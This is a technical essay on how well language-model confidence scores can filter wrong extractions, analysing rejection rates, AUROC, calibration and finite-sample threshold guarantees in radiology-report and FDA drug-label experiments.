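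The 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including those the model declined to answer. That is a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot gives its users wrong answers, but a company filling a database cares about the share of accepted values that are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.71, the simulated model accepts 48% of its correct answers. These make up 36% of all questions, and accepted wrong answers make up another 5%, so about 12% of the accepted answers are wrong. At an AUROC of 0.85, the same calculation gives about 8.5%.

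A target of 5% errors among accepted answers is much harder to meet. With 75% accuracy, T must be 6.3 times F. Under the simulation's two distributions, this discards about 97% of the correct answers. With normally distributed scores and the same AUROC of 0.71, the loss would be 94%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the shape of the distributions. With normal scores, the loss would fall to about 46% at an AUROC of 0.85 and about 10% at 0.95. The simulation illustrates its point about calibration well, but applying its figures to a filter for extracted data would greatly underestimate the loss.

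In the range of 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found in their review, meeting a strict target would therefore require rejecting much of the data. Their examples include the average of 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues found over 30 combinations of model and task. Savage and colleagues found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions. Kang and colleagues reported 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies.

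These values come from a review of models that answer factual questions from memory, where an error often means that the model never learned the fact. An extraction model is given the document, and its typical errors are different, such as misreading a digit or taking the delivery date for the invoice date. Its scores might separate such errors from correct answers better or worse, and only a test on labelled extractions can show which.

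## Radiology reports read by GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick

Shrestha and Kim's chest X-ray experiment directly tests how much the base error rate and the ranking each matter. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick had similar F1 scores on the 100 reports, but keeping errors among accepted entities to 10% required rejecting 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and only 19.6% of Llama's.

Shrestha and Kim conclude that the amount of rejection depends on "confidence discriminability, not just extraction accuracy", and that Llama's scores separate correct from incorrect extractions better than GPT-4.1's. But GPT-4.1 also made more errors before filtering, which alone may explain the whole gap.

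### The reports and the reference labels

The reference labels come from RadGraph, a dataset of annotated chest X-ray reports. *RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) defines an entity as one or more adjacent words and sorts entities into four types: anatomy, and observations that are definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. In the phrase "no pleural effusion", "pleural" is anatomy and "effusion" is an observation that is definitely absent.

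Shrestha and Kim gave each model five worked examples in the prompt. The confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and an extraction counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the 2,763 reference entities. They chose the threshold on half the reports and tested it on the other half.

The 100 reports probably come from two hospitals, although the paper describes them all as coming from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. RadGraph's test set has 50 reports from MIMIC-CXR and 50 from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. Two radiologists labelled every report and marked an average of 2,766 entities each, of which only 1,293 were in the Boston reports. The paper's total of 2,763 entities therefore fits one radiologist's labels for the whole test set.

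The source of the reports matters because the radiologists agreed less on the Stanford half. When Jain and colleagues scored one radiologist against the other, requiring the same words and entity type, F1 was 0.988 on the Boston reports and 0.928 on the Stanford reports. Weighted by the number of entities, the average is about 0.956, so more than 4% of one radiologist's entities had no exact match in the other's list.

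Some of these disagreements have little to do with understanding the report. For example, one radiologist marked "cephalad portion" as a single entity and the other marked it as two. A model that divides a phrase differently from the reference is counted as wrong, but there is no reason for its token probabilities to be low. Such errors make any confidence score look worse at ranking than it is.

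### Rejection rates at different targets

Shrestha and Kim repeated the calculation for a range of target error rates and found that the results changed sharply with the target. At a 5% target, neither model had a usable threshold. At 10%, filtering rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 19.6% of Llama's. Llama needs no filter for targets above about 13.5%, and GPT-4.1 needs none above about 20.2%. Filtering is therefore both possible and useful only over a fairly narrow range of targets, especially for Llama.

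The failure at 5% is less surprising given how often the radiologists disagreed. A second radiologist, judged against the first, would have had an error rate only slightly below that target. A filter could still do better if the scores could be used to identify the entities that nobody disputes and it accepted only those.

The table compares the two models at the 10% target. The last two rows follow from the precision and the acceptance condition.

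| | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Entity F1 | 0.826 | 0.841 |
| Precision | 0.798 | 0.865 |
| ECE | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| Rejected at a 10% target | 59.3% | 19.6% |
| Required ratio of T to F | 2.28 | 1.40 |
| Rejected by a perfect ranker | 11.3% | 3.9% |

GPT-4.1's correct extractions must pass the threshold at 2.28 times the rate of its incorrect ones, compared with 1.40 times for Llama. The two models would differ by about 7 points if ranking were perfect, but the same difference in precision can produce a much larger gap when ranking is weak.

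At these rates, GPT-4.1 would return about 2,965 entities across all 100 reports and send 1,760 of them to review, of which about 1,280 would be correct. Llama would return about 2,610 and send 510 to review, of which about 370 would be correct. With either model, nearly three quarters of the entities the reviewer checks would already be correct. Without a reviewer, GPT-4.1's accepted output would contain only 39% of the reference entities, compared with 68% for Llama.

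The published rates are less certain for two reasons. First, the paper's rejection and coverage columns do not add up to 100%, although they should if both describe the same extractions. One column may describe the reports used to choose the threshold, and the other the test reports. Second, both models had error rates above 10% on the test half, so meeting the target there would have required different thresholds.

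The abstract of the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 gives much lower rejection rates, 9% to 13%. Those figures come from a procedure that aims for about 90% coverage and does not limit the error rate among accepted entities. A system can always reach high coverage by setting a low threshold, so the lower rejection rates are no evidence that a 10% error target can be met while rejecting few entities.

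### Why calibration error does not settle the question

Shrestha and Kim report ECE but not AUROC. Llama's ECE is lower than GPT-4.1's (0.085 compared with 0.147), but most of the difference appears to come from precision rather than from better confidence scores.

Both models were overconfident on the radiology reports. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average score minus its accuracy. Adding ECE to accuracy would then give an average score of 0.798 + 0.147 = 0.945 for GPT-4.1 and 0.865 + 0.085 = 0.950 for Llama, so the two models would be about equally confident even though GPT-4.1 was wrong more often. Recalibrating GPT-4.1's scores with a single increasing mapping would leave its 59.3% rejection rate unchanged.

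*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports AUROC for the same two models on a different task. Models answered questions and stated the probability that their answers were correct. The questions came from Natural Questions (real Google searches), SciQ (multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

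| Question set | AUROC, GPT-4.1 | AUROC, Llama 4 Maverick | ECE, GPT-4.1 | ECE, Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.715 | 0.727 | 0.322 | 0.077 |
| SciQ | 0.895 | 0.853 | 0.021 | 0.003 |
| SimpleQA | 0.632 | 0.624 | 0.325 | 0.336 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4.1's ECE was four times Llama's, but their AUROCs differed by only 0.012. On SciQ, Llama was better calibrated but worse at ranking answers. Mbacke and colleagues reduced GPT-4.1's ECE on Natural Questions from 0.322 to 0.016 with temperature scaling, without changing the order of the answers.

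These are verbalized scores for answers to questions, so they provide little evidence about how well token probabilities rank extracted entities. They show, however, that these two models can differ greatly in ECE without differing in how well their scores rank answers.

### Splitting the gap

The published rejection rates allow a rough estimate of how well each model's scores rank extractions. The estimate is not a result from Shrestha and Kim's paper, and it rests on several assumptions. The calculation takes the rejection rate at face value, assumes that exactly 10% of accepted extractions are wrong, and uses the precision measured on all 100 reports. With c for coverage, a for precision and α for the target, the shares of correct and incorrect extractions that pass are

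$$T=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,c}{a},\qquad F=\frac{\alpha\, c}{1-a}$$

For GPT-4.1, coverage is 40.7%, so T is 0.459 and F is 0.201. For Llama, coverage is 80.4%, so T is 0.837 and F is 0.596. Each pair is one point on the model's ROC curve. Under the earlier model of normally distributed scores with equal spread, one point is enough to determine d, and therefore the whole curve:

$$d=\Phi^{-1}(T)-\Phi^{-1}(F)$$

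This gives d = 0.733 for GPT-4.1 and 0.738 for Llama, and an AUROC of 0.70 for both. On these figures, the models rank their extractions equally well. If GPT-4.1 kept its d but had Llama's precision, it would reject about 20% of its extractions, almost exactly Llama's share. The base error rate would then explain the entire 40-point gap.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to precision. The threshold came from only half of the reports, and Llama's precision on those reports could easily have differed from 86.5% by a point or more. The next table shows the estimate if Llama's precision was 85% or 87%, with GPT-4.1's held at 79.8%.

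| Llama's precision | Llama's implied AUROC | Points due to the base error rate | Points due to ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.75 | 23 to 30 | 10 to 17 |
| 86.5% | 0.70 | about 40 | about 0 |
| 87% | 0.68 | 43 to 47 | −7 to −3 |

The ranges arise because the two causes interact, so the split between them depends on which one changes first. At the 85% precision level, for example, giving GPT-4.1 Llama's precision lowers its rejection rate from 59.3% to about 30%, and then giving it Llama's ranking lowers the rate to 19.6%. In the opposite order, the better ranking lowers the rate to about 42%, and the higher precision then lowers it to 19.6%. Neither order is more correct. A negative number in the last column means that Llama's ranking is worse than GPT-4.1's, which reduces the benefit of Llama's higher precision.

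In all three rows, the base error rate accounts for more than half of the gap. The table doesn't show whether Llama's scores rank better, because a two-point change in its precision would reverse the answer.

The estimates also depend on the assumption of equal spread. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) explains how to check this assumption by converting both axes of the ROC curve to normal quantiles. If the scores are normally distributed, the curve becomes a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the incorrect answers' scores divided by that of the correct answers' scores, so equal spread gives a slope of 1. One point per model is not enough to measure the slope, but we can still see how much the estimates depend on it.

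With a slope of 0.8 and the published precisions, the implied AUROC is 0.67 for GPT-4.1 and 0.73 for Llama. With a slope of 1.25, it is 0.72 for GPT-4.1 and 0.66 for Llama. The order reverses because the thresholds fall on different parts of the curve. GPT-4.1's threshold admits only its most confident extractions, while Llama's admits most of its output.

The experiment gives some reason to prefer the higher slope. Under equal spread, a strict enough threshold can meet any error target, and the estimated curves imply that both models could reach 5% errors if about 93% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 74% of Llama's were rejected. In the experiment, neither model could reach 5%. A slope of 1.25 reproduces this failure because some incorrect extractions then score so high that they remain however strict the threshold is. At that slope, Llama has no advantage in ranking, even if its precision is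 only 85%. The evidence is weak because a cautious procedure for choosing thresholds could also fail to reach 5% on so few reports.

Computing AUROC directly from the scores would avoid these assumptions. *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026), which converts d to AUROC in the same way to compare sets of medical photographs, reports both the directly computed AUROC and the value implied by the normal model. Doing the same for the radiology extractions would show whether the explanation based on discrimination is right.

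### Results by type of entity

The four entity types had very different error rates, which affects the comparison between the models. More than 90% of Llama's extractions were correct for observations marked as present or absent. Almost all of these can therefore be accepted at a 10% error target, even if every extraction has the same score and the scores can't rank them.

These two types make up about 54% of the entities in RadGraph's test set. If Llama returns the four types in roughly the same proportions as the test set, and at least 90% of its entities of these two types are correct, then its overall precision of 86.5% implies a precision of at most about 82% on anatomy and uncertain observations together. Uncertain observations are rare, so most of the need for filtering must come from anatomy.

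Anatomy is also the best entity type for comparing the models, because both models' anatomy extractions need filtering. A separate threshold for anatomy rejected 57.3% of GPT-4.1's extractions and 41.4% of Llama's. That gap is 16 points, compared with 40 overall, so much of the overall difference comes from entity types where Llama's extractions need hardly any filtering.

Even the remaining 16-point gap could arise without better ranking. Under the model with equal spread, two extractors with the same AUROC of 0.70 would reject 57.3% and 41.4% if their precision was about 80% and 83%. These precisions are illustrative, but they show that a small difference in accuracy could produce the gap. The modeled rejection rate is especially sensitive to accuracy here because the error rates are not far above the target, where each additional error requires a lot of extra rejection.

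The reference contains only 88 uncertain observations, too few to support a comparison, and Shrestha and Kim warn that this limits the analysis by category. People also find these observations hard to label. In the Stanford reports, the two radiologists' F1 against each other was 0.757 for uncertain observations, compared with 0.917 for those definitely present. Shrestha and Kim give the example of a model that labels a finding as definitely present when the report says that it "cannot be excluded". The model may assign high probability to the words it copied even though the label is wrong.

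For a hospital using Llama, a separate threshold for each entity type would concentrate review on anatomy. Anatomy accounts for about 42% of the reference entities, so rejecting 41.4% of anatomy extractions would send roughly 17% of all extractions to review, close to the 19.6% that the single threshold rejects.

### Token probabilities on heart scans

An AUROC of about 0.70 is not unusually low for token probabilities on radiology text. In *Distinguishing Extraction Failures and Clinical Discordance with LLM Uncertainty on Radiology Reports* (Aguirre-Chavez, Malkasian and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.3 70B read reports of CT scans of the coronary arteries and placed the narrowing of each vessel in one of six categories. Radiologists then labelled the same reports. The model's category differed from theirs for 110 of 1,077 vessels, a base error rate of 10.2%, and 103 of these errors were off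 by one category.

The best of ten confidence measures was the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens at the least certain point in the category. On its own, it had an AUROC of only 0.580. The half of the vessels with the highest scores contained 41 errors among about 539 vessels, so rejecting the other half would reduce the error rate only from 10.2% to 7.6%. Under the normal model, reaching a 5% error rate would require rejecting about 99% of the vessels.

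The score became much more useful when combined with other information. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues first predicted errors without the model's confidence, using only the extracted category, the patient's calcium score and the vessel's name. This gave an AUROC of 0.783 after correcting for overfitting. Adding the token-probability measure raised it to 0.845. With normally distributed scores and a 5% target, these AUROCs correspond to rejection rates of about 27% and 16%.

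The gain from knowing the category and the vessel resembles the pattern in RadGraph, where the likelihood of an error depends heavily on the type of entity. A filter that uses only the token probabilities ignores this information. The heart-scan results still need to be tested on new patients, because the correction for overfitting used the same patients as the original analysis.

A correctly extracted finding can still be clinically wrong. Aguirre-Chavez and colleagues compared the scan reports with a later invasive examination of the same arteries. Among 138 vessels with both kinds of reference, the scan and the examination disagreed about a serious blockage in 42, and the model had extracted 38 of those correctly. The confidence measure added little when predicting these disagreements. It may help find text that the model misread, but it is not a reliable way to find reports that were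 wrong about the patient.

### Reducing errors before filtering

A more accurate extractor might make the filter unnecessary at a 10% error target. In 2021, Jain and colleagues trained a much smaller language model on 425 labelled MIMIC-CXR reports. Its entity F1 was 0.940 on the Boston test reports and 0.905 on the Stanford ones, or about 0.92 overall, well above GPT-4.1 and Llama with five examples in the prompt. If its precision is similar to its F1, about 8% of its extractions are wrong, which would meet the target without filtering.

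The comparison is approximate because Jain and colleagues averaged the results over both radiologists' labels, while Shrestha and Kim's reference appears to contain only one radiologist's labels. The trained model also needed hundreds of labelled reports, whereas the prompts needed five examples and Shrestha and Kim used 50 labelled reports to choose their filter's threshold.

Both models that Shrestha and Kim tested date from 2025. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement. A hospital that switches models would have to measure the base error rate and the ranking again, and could no longer rely on the 59.3% rejection rate to estimate its review costs.

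## Choosing a threshold from a limited labelled sample

At a 10% target error rate, at least 90% of the radiology extractions that passed the filter should have been correct. On the half of the data that Shrestha and Kim kept for testing, 87.6% were correct for GPT-4.1 and 87.0% for Llama 4 Maverick. Shrestha and Kim say that their procedure guarantees the target on average, but it lacks a safety margin that such guarantees normally need.

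### Why the filter missed its target

Shrestha and Kim split the extracted entities at random. On the calibration half, they took the lowest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted extractions were wrong:

$$\hat\tau=\min\left\{t:\frac{\text{errors scoring at least }t}{\text{extractions scoring at least }t}\le\alpha\right\}$$

This rule includes no margin for sampling error. Even with a single threshold whose true error rate was exactly 10%, the error rate in a new sample would exceed 10% about half the time.

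Searching many thresholds makes the problem worse, because some look good by chance. Suppose 12% of extractions are wrong and the scores are unrelated to correctness, so every threshold has a true error rate of 12%. There is an 88% chance that the highest-scoring extraction in the sample is correct, in which case a threshold at that score has an observed error rate of zero and appears to meet the target.

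Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analyses the same rule and shows that the excess error depends on how far the threshold moves when one labelled example is removed. If the observed error rate crosses the target once and steeply, the threshold hardly moves. In a test with 1,000 calibration images, the estimated correction was 0.006, and accuracy was just below the 90% target. That correction applies to errors as a share of all images. For the error rate among accepted images, it must be divided by coverage, so the excess can be larger when a filter rejects many images. The printed bound omits this division.

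GPT-4.1's error rate changed slowly with the threshold. Lowering the target error rate from 15% to 10% reduced coverage on the test half from 61.7% to 44.5%, but raised accuracy only from 84.9% to 87.6%. A small sampling error in the observed error rate can therefore change the chosen threshold a lot.

Sampling noise could explain GPT-4.1's miss. Its threshold accepted roughly 600 extractions in the calibration half and 660 in the test half. The miss was 2.4 percentage points, and the difference between two error rates measured on samples of that size has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Llama's miss of 3.0 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to noise alone.

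The random split probably explains most of Llama's miss. With almost no filtering, Llama's extractions were 84.9% correct on the test half, compared with 86.5% overall. If both figures are based on the same extractions, the calibration half was about 88.1% correct, so the test half's error rate was about 3 percentage points higher before filtering. Only about one random split in 60 would produce such a large difference.

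If Llama's precision was 88.1% where its threshold was chosen, the AUROC implied by its rejection rate falls from 0.70 to about 0.63, while GPT-4.1's stays at 0.70. This strengthens the case that Llama needed less filtering because it made fewer errors, rather than because its scores better separated correct from incorrect extractions.

At the 5% target, the rule rejected every extraction. Shrestha and Kim attribute this to the base error rate of 15–20%, but that alone would not cause it. Under the printed rule, one correct extraction scoring above all the others would have given a threshold. Either many extractions tied for the highest score and more than 5% of them were wrong, or the software applied a condition that the paper doesn't mention.

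### How many labelled extractions a target requires

A valid procedure compares the target with an upper confidence bound instead of the observed error rate. For a threshold fixed in advance, the standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is exact for counts of errors. If w of m accepted extractions are wrong, the bound U is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{w}\binom{m}{j}U^{j}(1-U)^{m-j}=\delta$$

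Here δ is the allowed probability that the bound is too low, so δ = 0.05 gives 95% confidence. If the true error rate were above U, the probability of finding w or fewer errors in the sample would be below δ.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − U)^m = δ. To certify a target α, the sample must therefore satisfy

$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 accepted extractions for a 5% target and 299 for a 1% target. Rejected extractions don't count towards these numbers, so if the threshold accepts only 8% of extractions, someone has to label about 740 to get 59 accepted ones.

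These are minimum sample sizes, and a good threshold can easily fail with so few extractions. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 59 contains no errors only 55% of the time. A larger sample can certify a 5% limit even if it contains some errors. The limit allows one error in 93 extractions, two in 124 or four in 181. With 181 extractions, a threshold with a true error rate of 1% passes about 96% of the time.

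For the radiology data, a 10% error target would have required an observed error rate about two points lower. With 600 accepted calibration extractions, as for GPT-4.1, a threshold fixed in advance passes only if about 7.8% or fewer are wrong. With 1,050, as for Llama, the limit is about 8.4%.

Searching for a threshold requires more data than testing a single one. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. The table shows how many accepted extractions are then needed for 95% overall confidence if all of them are correct.

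| Thresholds tested | δ for each | 10% target | 5% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 51 | 104 | 528 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 73 | 149 | 757 |

The number of accepted extractions needed grows slowly with the number of thresholds tested. Testing 100 instead of one takes only about two and a half times as many. Another option is to choose a threshold on one part of the labelled data and check it on another. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) does this, and because it checks only one threshold, the check can use the full δ. If the check fails, testing a second threshold on the same checking data would again require a correction.

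### Risk-controlling prediction sets and monotone losses

Shrestha and Kim base their procedure on a method from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021). The original method returns a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one scan. Larger sets are less useful but miss the right answer less often.

The method computes an upper confidence bound on the average loss for each set size. It starts with the largest sets and shrinks them as long as the bound stays below the target. The true average loss of the chosen sets is then no higher than the target with probability at least 1 − δ.

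This search needs no correction because the loss can only rise as the sets shrink. The true loss therefore crosses the target at a single point. The search can go wrong only by continuing past that point, which requires the bound there to be below the true loss, and this happens with probability at most δ.

The radiology rule differs from this method in two ways. It uses the observed error rate where Bates and colleagues use an upper confidence bound, and the error rate among accepted items is not monotone in the threshold. For the ten invoice extractions, this rate rises from 12.5% to 25% as the threshold increases from 0.76 to 0.93. Angelopoulos notes that a related method, which controls the average loss without an upper confidence bound, can fail arbitrarily badly for losses that are not monotone.

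Raising the threshold can never increase the number of wrong values that enter a database per 100 values extracted, so the method of Bates and colleagues can limit that number. Limiting the number of wrong values per 100 values accepted requires a different argument.

### Testing thresholds one by one

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to be tested, so the error rate doesn't have to be monotone. The user first fixes a list of thresholds without looking at the calibration labels. For each one, the null hypothesis is that the true error rate exceeds the target. The p-value is the probability of seeing as few errors as the sample contains, or fewer, if the true rate were exactly α:

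$$p=\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(m,\alpha)\le w\bigr)$$

A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe. With the Bonferroni correction, a threshold passes if its p-value is at most δ divided by the number of thresholds on the list. The user can then choose any threshold that passed, usually the one that accepts the most data.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. It starts with the strictest threshold on the list, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A threshold is unsafe if its true error rate exceeds the target. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds even if the error rate rises and falls along the list.

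The procedure needs to start at a threshold that enough labelled extractions pass. If only one extraction passes the strictest threshold and it is correct, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is still 95%, so the test fails and the procedure stops before accepting anything. In an image-classification test with 5,000 calibration images, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that accepted fewer than 25 images. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives a simple version of the same procedure, but its formula omits the starting point.

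An earlier method, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), uses a binary search. It sorts the m labelled examples by score and tests a threshold in the middle. If the upper bound on the error rate is below the target, it tries a lower threshold next; otherwise, it tries a higher one. The search takes about log₂ m steps, so the method divides δ by that number. With 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, it tests ten thresholds at 0.5% each.

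The proof treats these thresholds as fixed in advance, although each one depends on the results of earlier tests. Dividing by log₂ m is still enough if the true error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises. In that case, when a safe threshold fails its test, the search moves to higher thresholds, which are also safe, so it can reach an unsafe threshold along only one path. If the error rate may not fall steadily, testing a fixed list of thresholds is safer.

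Geifman and El-Yaniv also report tighter bounds than their formula allows. On CIFAR-10 with a 1% target, the filter accepted about 3,900 of roughly 5,000 calibration images, of which about 31 were misclassified. The paper reports an upper bound on error of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence. The exact bound is about 1.3% for a single threshold and 1.5% after dividing δ by the 13 search steps. Test error stayed below the target in every experiment, but a sample of this size did not justify the stated confidence at that coverage.

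Some recent methods offer weaker guarantees. *LEC* (2025) guarantees the target only on average over possible calibration samples, so the threshold from any one sample can still miss it. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) claims only that its guarantee holds as the sample grows without limit, and recommends checking finite samples by repeating the split many times and counting how often the threshold misses the target. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a safety margin for the instability of the chosen threshold, because a threshold can meet the target on the calibration sample and still miss it on new data.

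### COIN

In *COIN* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Duan and colleagues apply the Clopper–Pearson bound to language-model answers. They compute the bound at each threshold and accept more answers as long as it stays within the target. They argue that no Bonferroni correction is needed because the true error rate is nearly monotone.

Fixed-sequence testing gives a better justification, since it doesn't require the error rate to be monotone. But the published formula requires every stricter threshold to pass too, and a threshold that accepts only one answer can never pass at the targets tested, so the formula taken literally would accept nothing. The software must either start with a larger group of answers or choose the most lenient threshold that passes, even if stricter ones fail. The second option would invalidate the 95% confidence level. *Symmetry-Aware Likelihood-Orbit Aggregation for Selective Left-Right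 Claim Verification* (2026) takes the second option and so claims no finite-sample guarantee.

In the experiments, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had a base error rate of about 16.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. With a target error rate of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers. The average error rate among accepted test answers was 14.2% when COIN used half the data for calibration and 13.1% when it used only a tenth. As expected, the smaller sample left a wider margin below the target.

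These averages cover 100 random splits, so they don't show how often a split missed the target. The results for another model, Vicuna-13B, give a clue. At a 25% target, COIN kept 79% of the correct answers with the exact bound and 92% with the Hoeffding bound, a simpler approximation. The higher figure for the Hoeffding bound looks impossible, because that bound is never tighter than the exact one and so cannot accept more answers.

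This is because Wang and colleagues counted a split as keeping 0% of correct answers if its test error exceeded the target. If both versions used the same splits, the exact version must have exceeded the target in at least 13% of them. The 95% guarantee could still hold, because it applies to the true error rate, and the error on a finite test set can exceed the target when the true rate does not. But a company that audits its accepted data may find error above the target more often than the 5% of the time it expects.

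### Errors that occur together

The binomial formulas assume that errors are independent, but extractions from the same document often share a cause of error, such as a poor scan or an unusual layout. In an extreme case, 59 accepted fields might come from six invoices, each either entirely right or entirely wrong. The sample then contains six independent observations, and finding no errors in them shows only that the error rate is below about 39%.

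Usually the correlation is weaker but still matters. If each document contributes k accepted extractions whose errors have correlation ρ, then n extractions provide as much information as n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. The models returned nearly 30 entities per radiology report. With 30 per report and a correlation of only 0.05, 600 extractions would provide as much information as about 245 independent ones.

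Shrestha and Kim's random split hides this problem because entities from the same report can fall into both halves. The test half then resembles the calibration half more closely than new reports would, so even 87% may be optimistic for a hospital's next batch. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Singapore bank's study of financial documents, splits its data by whole document.

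Splitting by document makes the test realistic but doesn't make the binomial bound valid. For a valid bound, one can calculate each document's number of accepted errors minus α times its number of accepted extractions. If the average of this difference over all documents is at most zero, the accepted error rate meets the target. Learn Then Test can use a bound on that average, with documents as the independent units.

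### Wrong reference labels

A larger sample doesn't correct a biased reference. Let r be the true error rate among accepted extractions, u the share of wrong extractions that the reference marks as correct, and v the share of correct ones that it marks as wrong. The observed error rate is then

$$r_{\text{obs}}=(1-u)\,r+v\,(1-r)$$

If a lenient reference misses 30% of errors and marks no correct extraction as wrong, an observed error rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of 7.1%. The filter would therefore exceed a 5% error target, and labelling more extractions using the same reference would not fix this.

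Jin and colleagues' rule for comparing dates is lenient in this way. Two dates count as the same if they share at least two components, such as the month and the year, so the impossible date 2024-02-31 from the opening invoice example would count as a correct extraction of February 12, 2024.

A strict reference has the opposite effect. If 4% of correct accepted extractions fail to match the reference exactly, which is plausible given how often the two radiologists disagreed, a 5% target allows a true error rate of only about 1%. The filter is then much safer than it appears, but it sends far more extractions to review than it needs to.

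Labelling mistakes matter most when the target error rate is low. If the target is 1%, wrongly labelling 1% of correct extractions as errors uses up the whole allowance. Rechecking the apparent errors is therefore worthwhile, and it is quick because there are few of them. Finding errors mislabelled as correct takes longer because someone has to recheck a sample of the extractions that passed.

### Small categories

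Setting a separate threshold for each type of field requires enough labelled extractions of each type. Llama returned about 115 uncertain observations in the radiology reports, so the half used for calibration contained about 57. Certifying a 5% error rate takes at least 59, even if all are correct. Fewer than half of the uncertain observations were correct, so more labels alone would not have helped.

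Certifying several categories together also requires a correction. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) divides δ among the groups and removes those that are too small to pass even without errors. With four entity types and a 5% error target, each type would need at least 86 accepted extractions, all correct, for 95% confidence in all four results.

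A single threshold for all types needs fewer labels, but it controls only the average error rate. If 90% of accepted extractions come from types with a 2% error rate and the rest from a type with a 30% error rate, the overall rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target despite the high error rate for that one type.

### Guarantees for scores that rank poorly

A valid procedure can always meet its target by accepting nothing, but then the filter saves no work. This will happen at least 95% of the time if the base error rate is above the target and the scores carry no information, because every threshold is unsafe.

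Real scores can come close to this. Jin and colleagues tested Learn Then Test with scores from two models that read document images. The models' own confidence scores had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74 for predicting which fields were correct. At a 10% target, the system could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of the fields using those scores, leaving people to check the rest. More labelled data would allow a smaller safety margin, but the base error rate and the ranking would still limit coverage.

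## Drug labels with few errors and high rejection rates

Shrestha and Kim's other experiment used 1,000 drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), on which GPT-4.1 made far fewer mistakes. GPT-4.1 extracted drug names, conditions, side effects and other entities. Overall, 97.7% of the extractions were correct and ECE was only 0.018. Yet in two sections of the labels, where about one extraction in 20 was wrong, meeting a 5% error target meant rejecting 59.8% and 41.5% of the extractions.

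### The experiment

Shrestha and Kim took the labels from a set of 2,437 asthma drugs. GPT-4.1 extracted 128,906 entities from eight standard sections of the labels. The confidence score was again the geometric mean of the token probabilities. GPT-5-mini then compared each entity with the label's text and graded it from 0 (unsupported) to 3 (fully verified). Only a grade of 3 counted as correct.

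The results cover the 110,664 entities that had both a grade and a confidence score, of which 108,107 were correct. The other 14% of entities lacked a grade, a score or both. Any entity without a confidence score would have to go to review, whatever the threshold. The results omit the Warnings section because it had no valid entities.

| Section of the label | Entities | Wrong before filtering | ECE | Brier score | Rejected at a 5% target |
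|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse Reactions | 63,442 | 1.3% | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Indications & Usage | 34,895 | 2.1% | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0% |
| Drug Interactions | 7,251 | about 5% | 0.055 | 0.051 | 59.8% |
| Contraindications | 2,109 | about 5% | 0.041 | 0.048 | 41.5% |
| Pregnancy | 545 | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.4% |
| Pediatric Use | 1,954 | 25.7% | 0.214 | 0.236 | 100% |
| Geriatric Use | 468 | 0% | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
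| All sections | 110,664 | 2.3% | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0% |

### Drug Interactions and Contraindications

Shrestha and Kim don't give the accuracy for Drug Interactions and Contraindications before filtering, but it can be estimated closely from their other figures. GPT-4.1 made 2,557 errors, about 2,060 of them in the other five sections. That leaves about 495 errors among the 9,360 entities in these two sections, or about 5.3%. Given rounding and sampling error in the published accuracies, the rate could be from about 4.5% to 6%.

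With an error rate of 5.3% and a target of 5%, a perfect ranker would reject 0.3% of the entities. Even a mediocre score should meet the target with few rejections, because correct extractions need to pass at only 1.06 times the rate of incorrect ones. Under the normal model, a score with an AUROC of 0.70, the value estimated for the radiology reports, would reject about 2%.

The actual rejection rate of 59.8% for Drug Interactions implies an AUROC of about 0.52, which is barely better than chance. Even if that section's error rate was 6.5% rather than 5.3%, the implied AUROC is only about 0.57. The high rejection rate here comes from poor ranking, since the base error rate is almost at the target, whereas on the radiology reports the base error rate could explain the whole difference between the two models.

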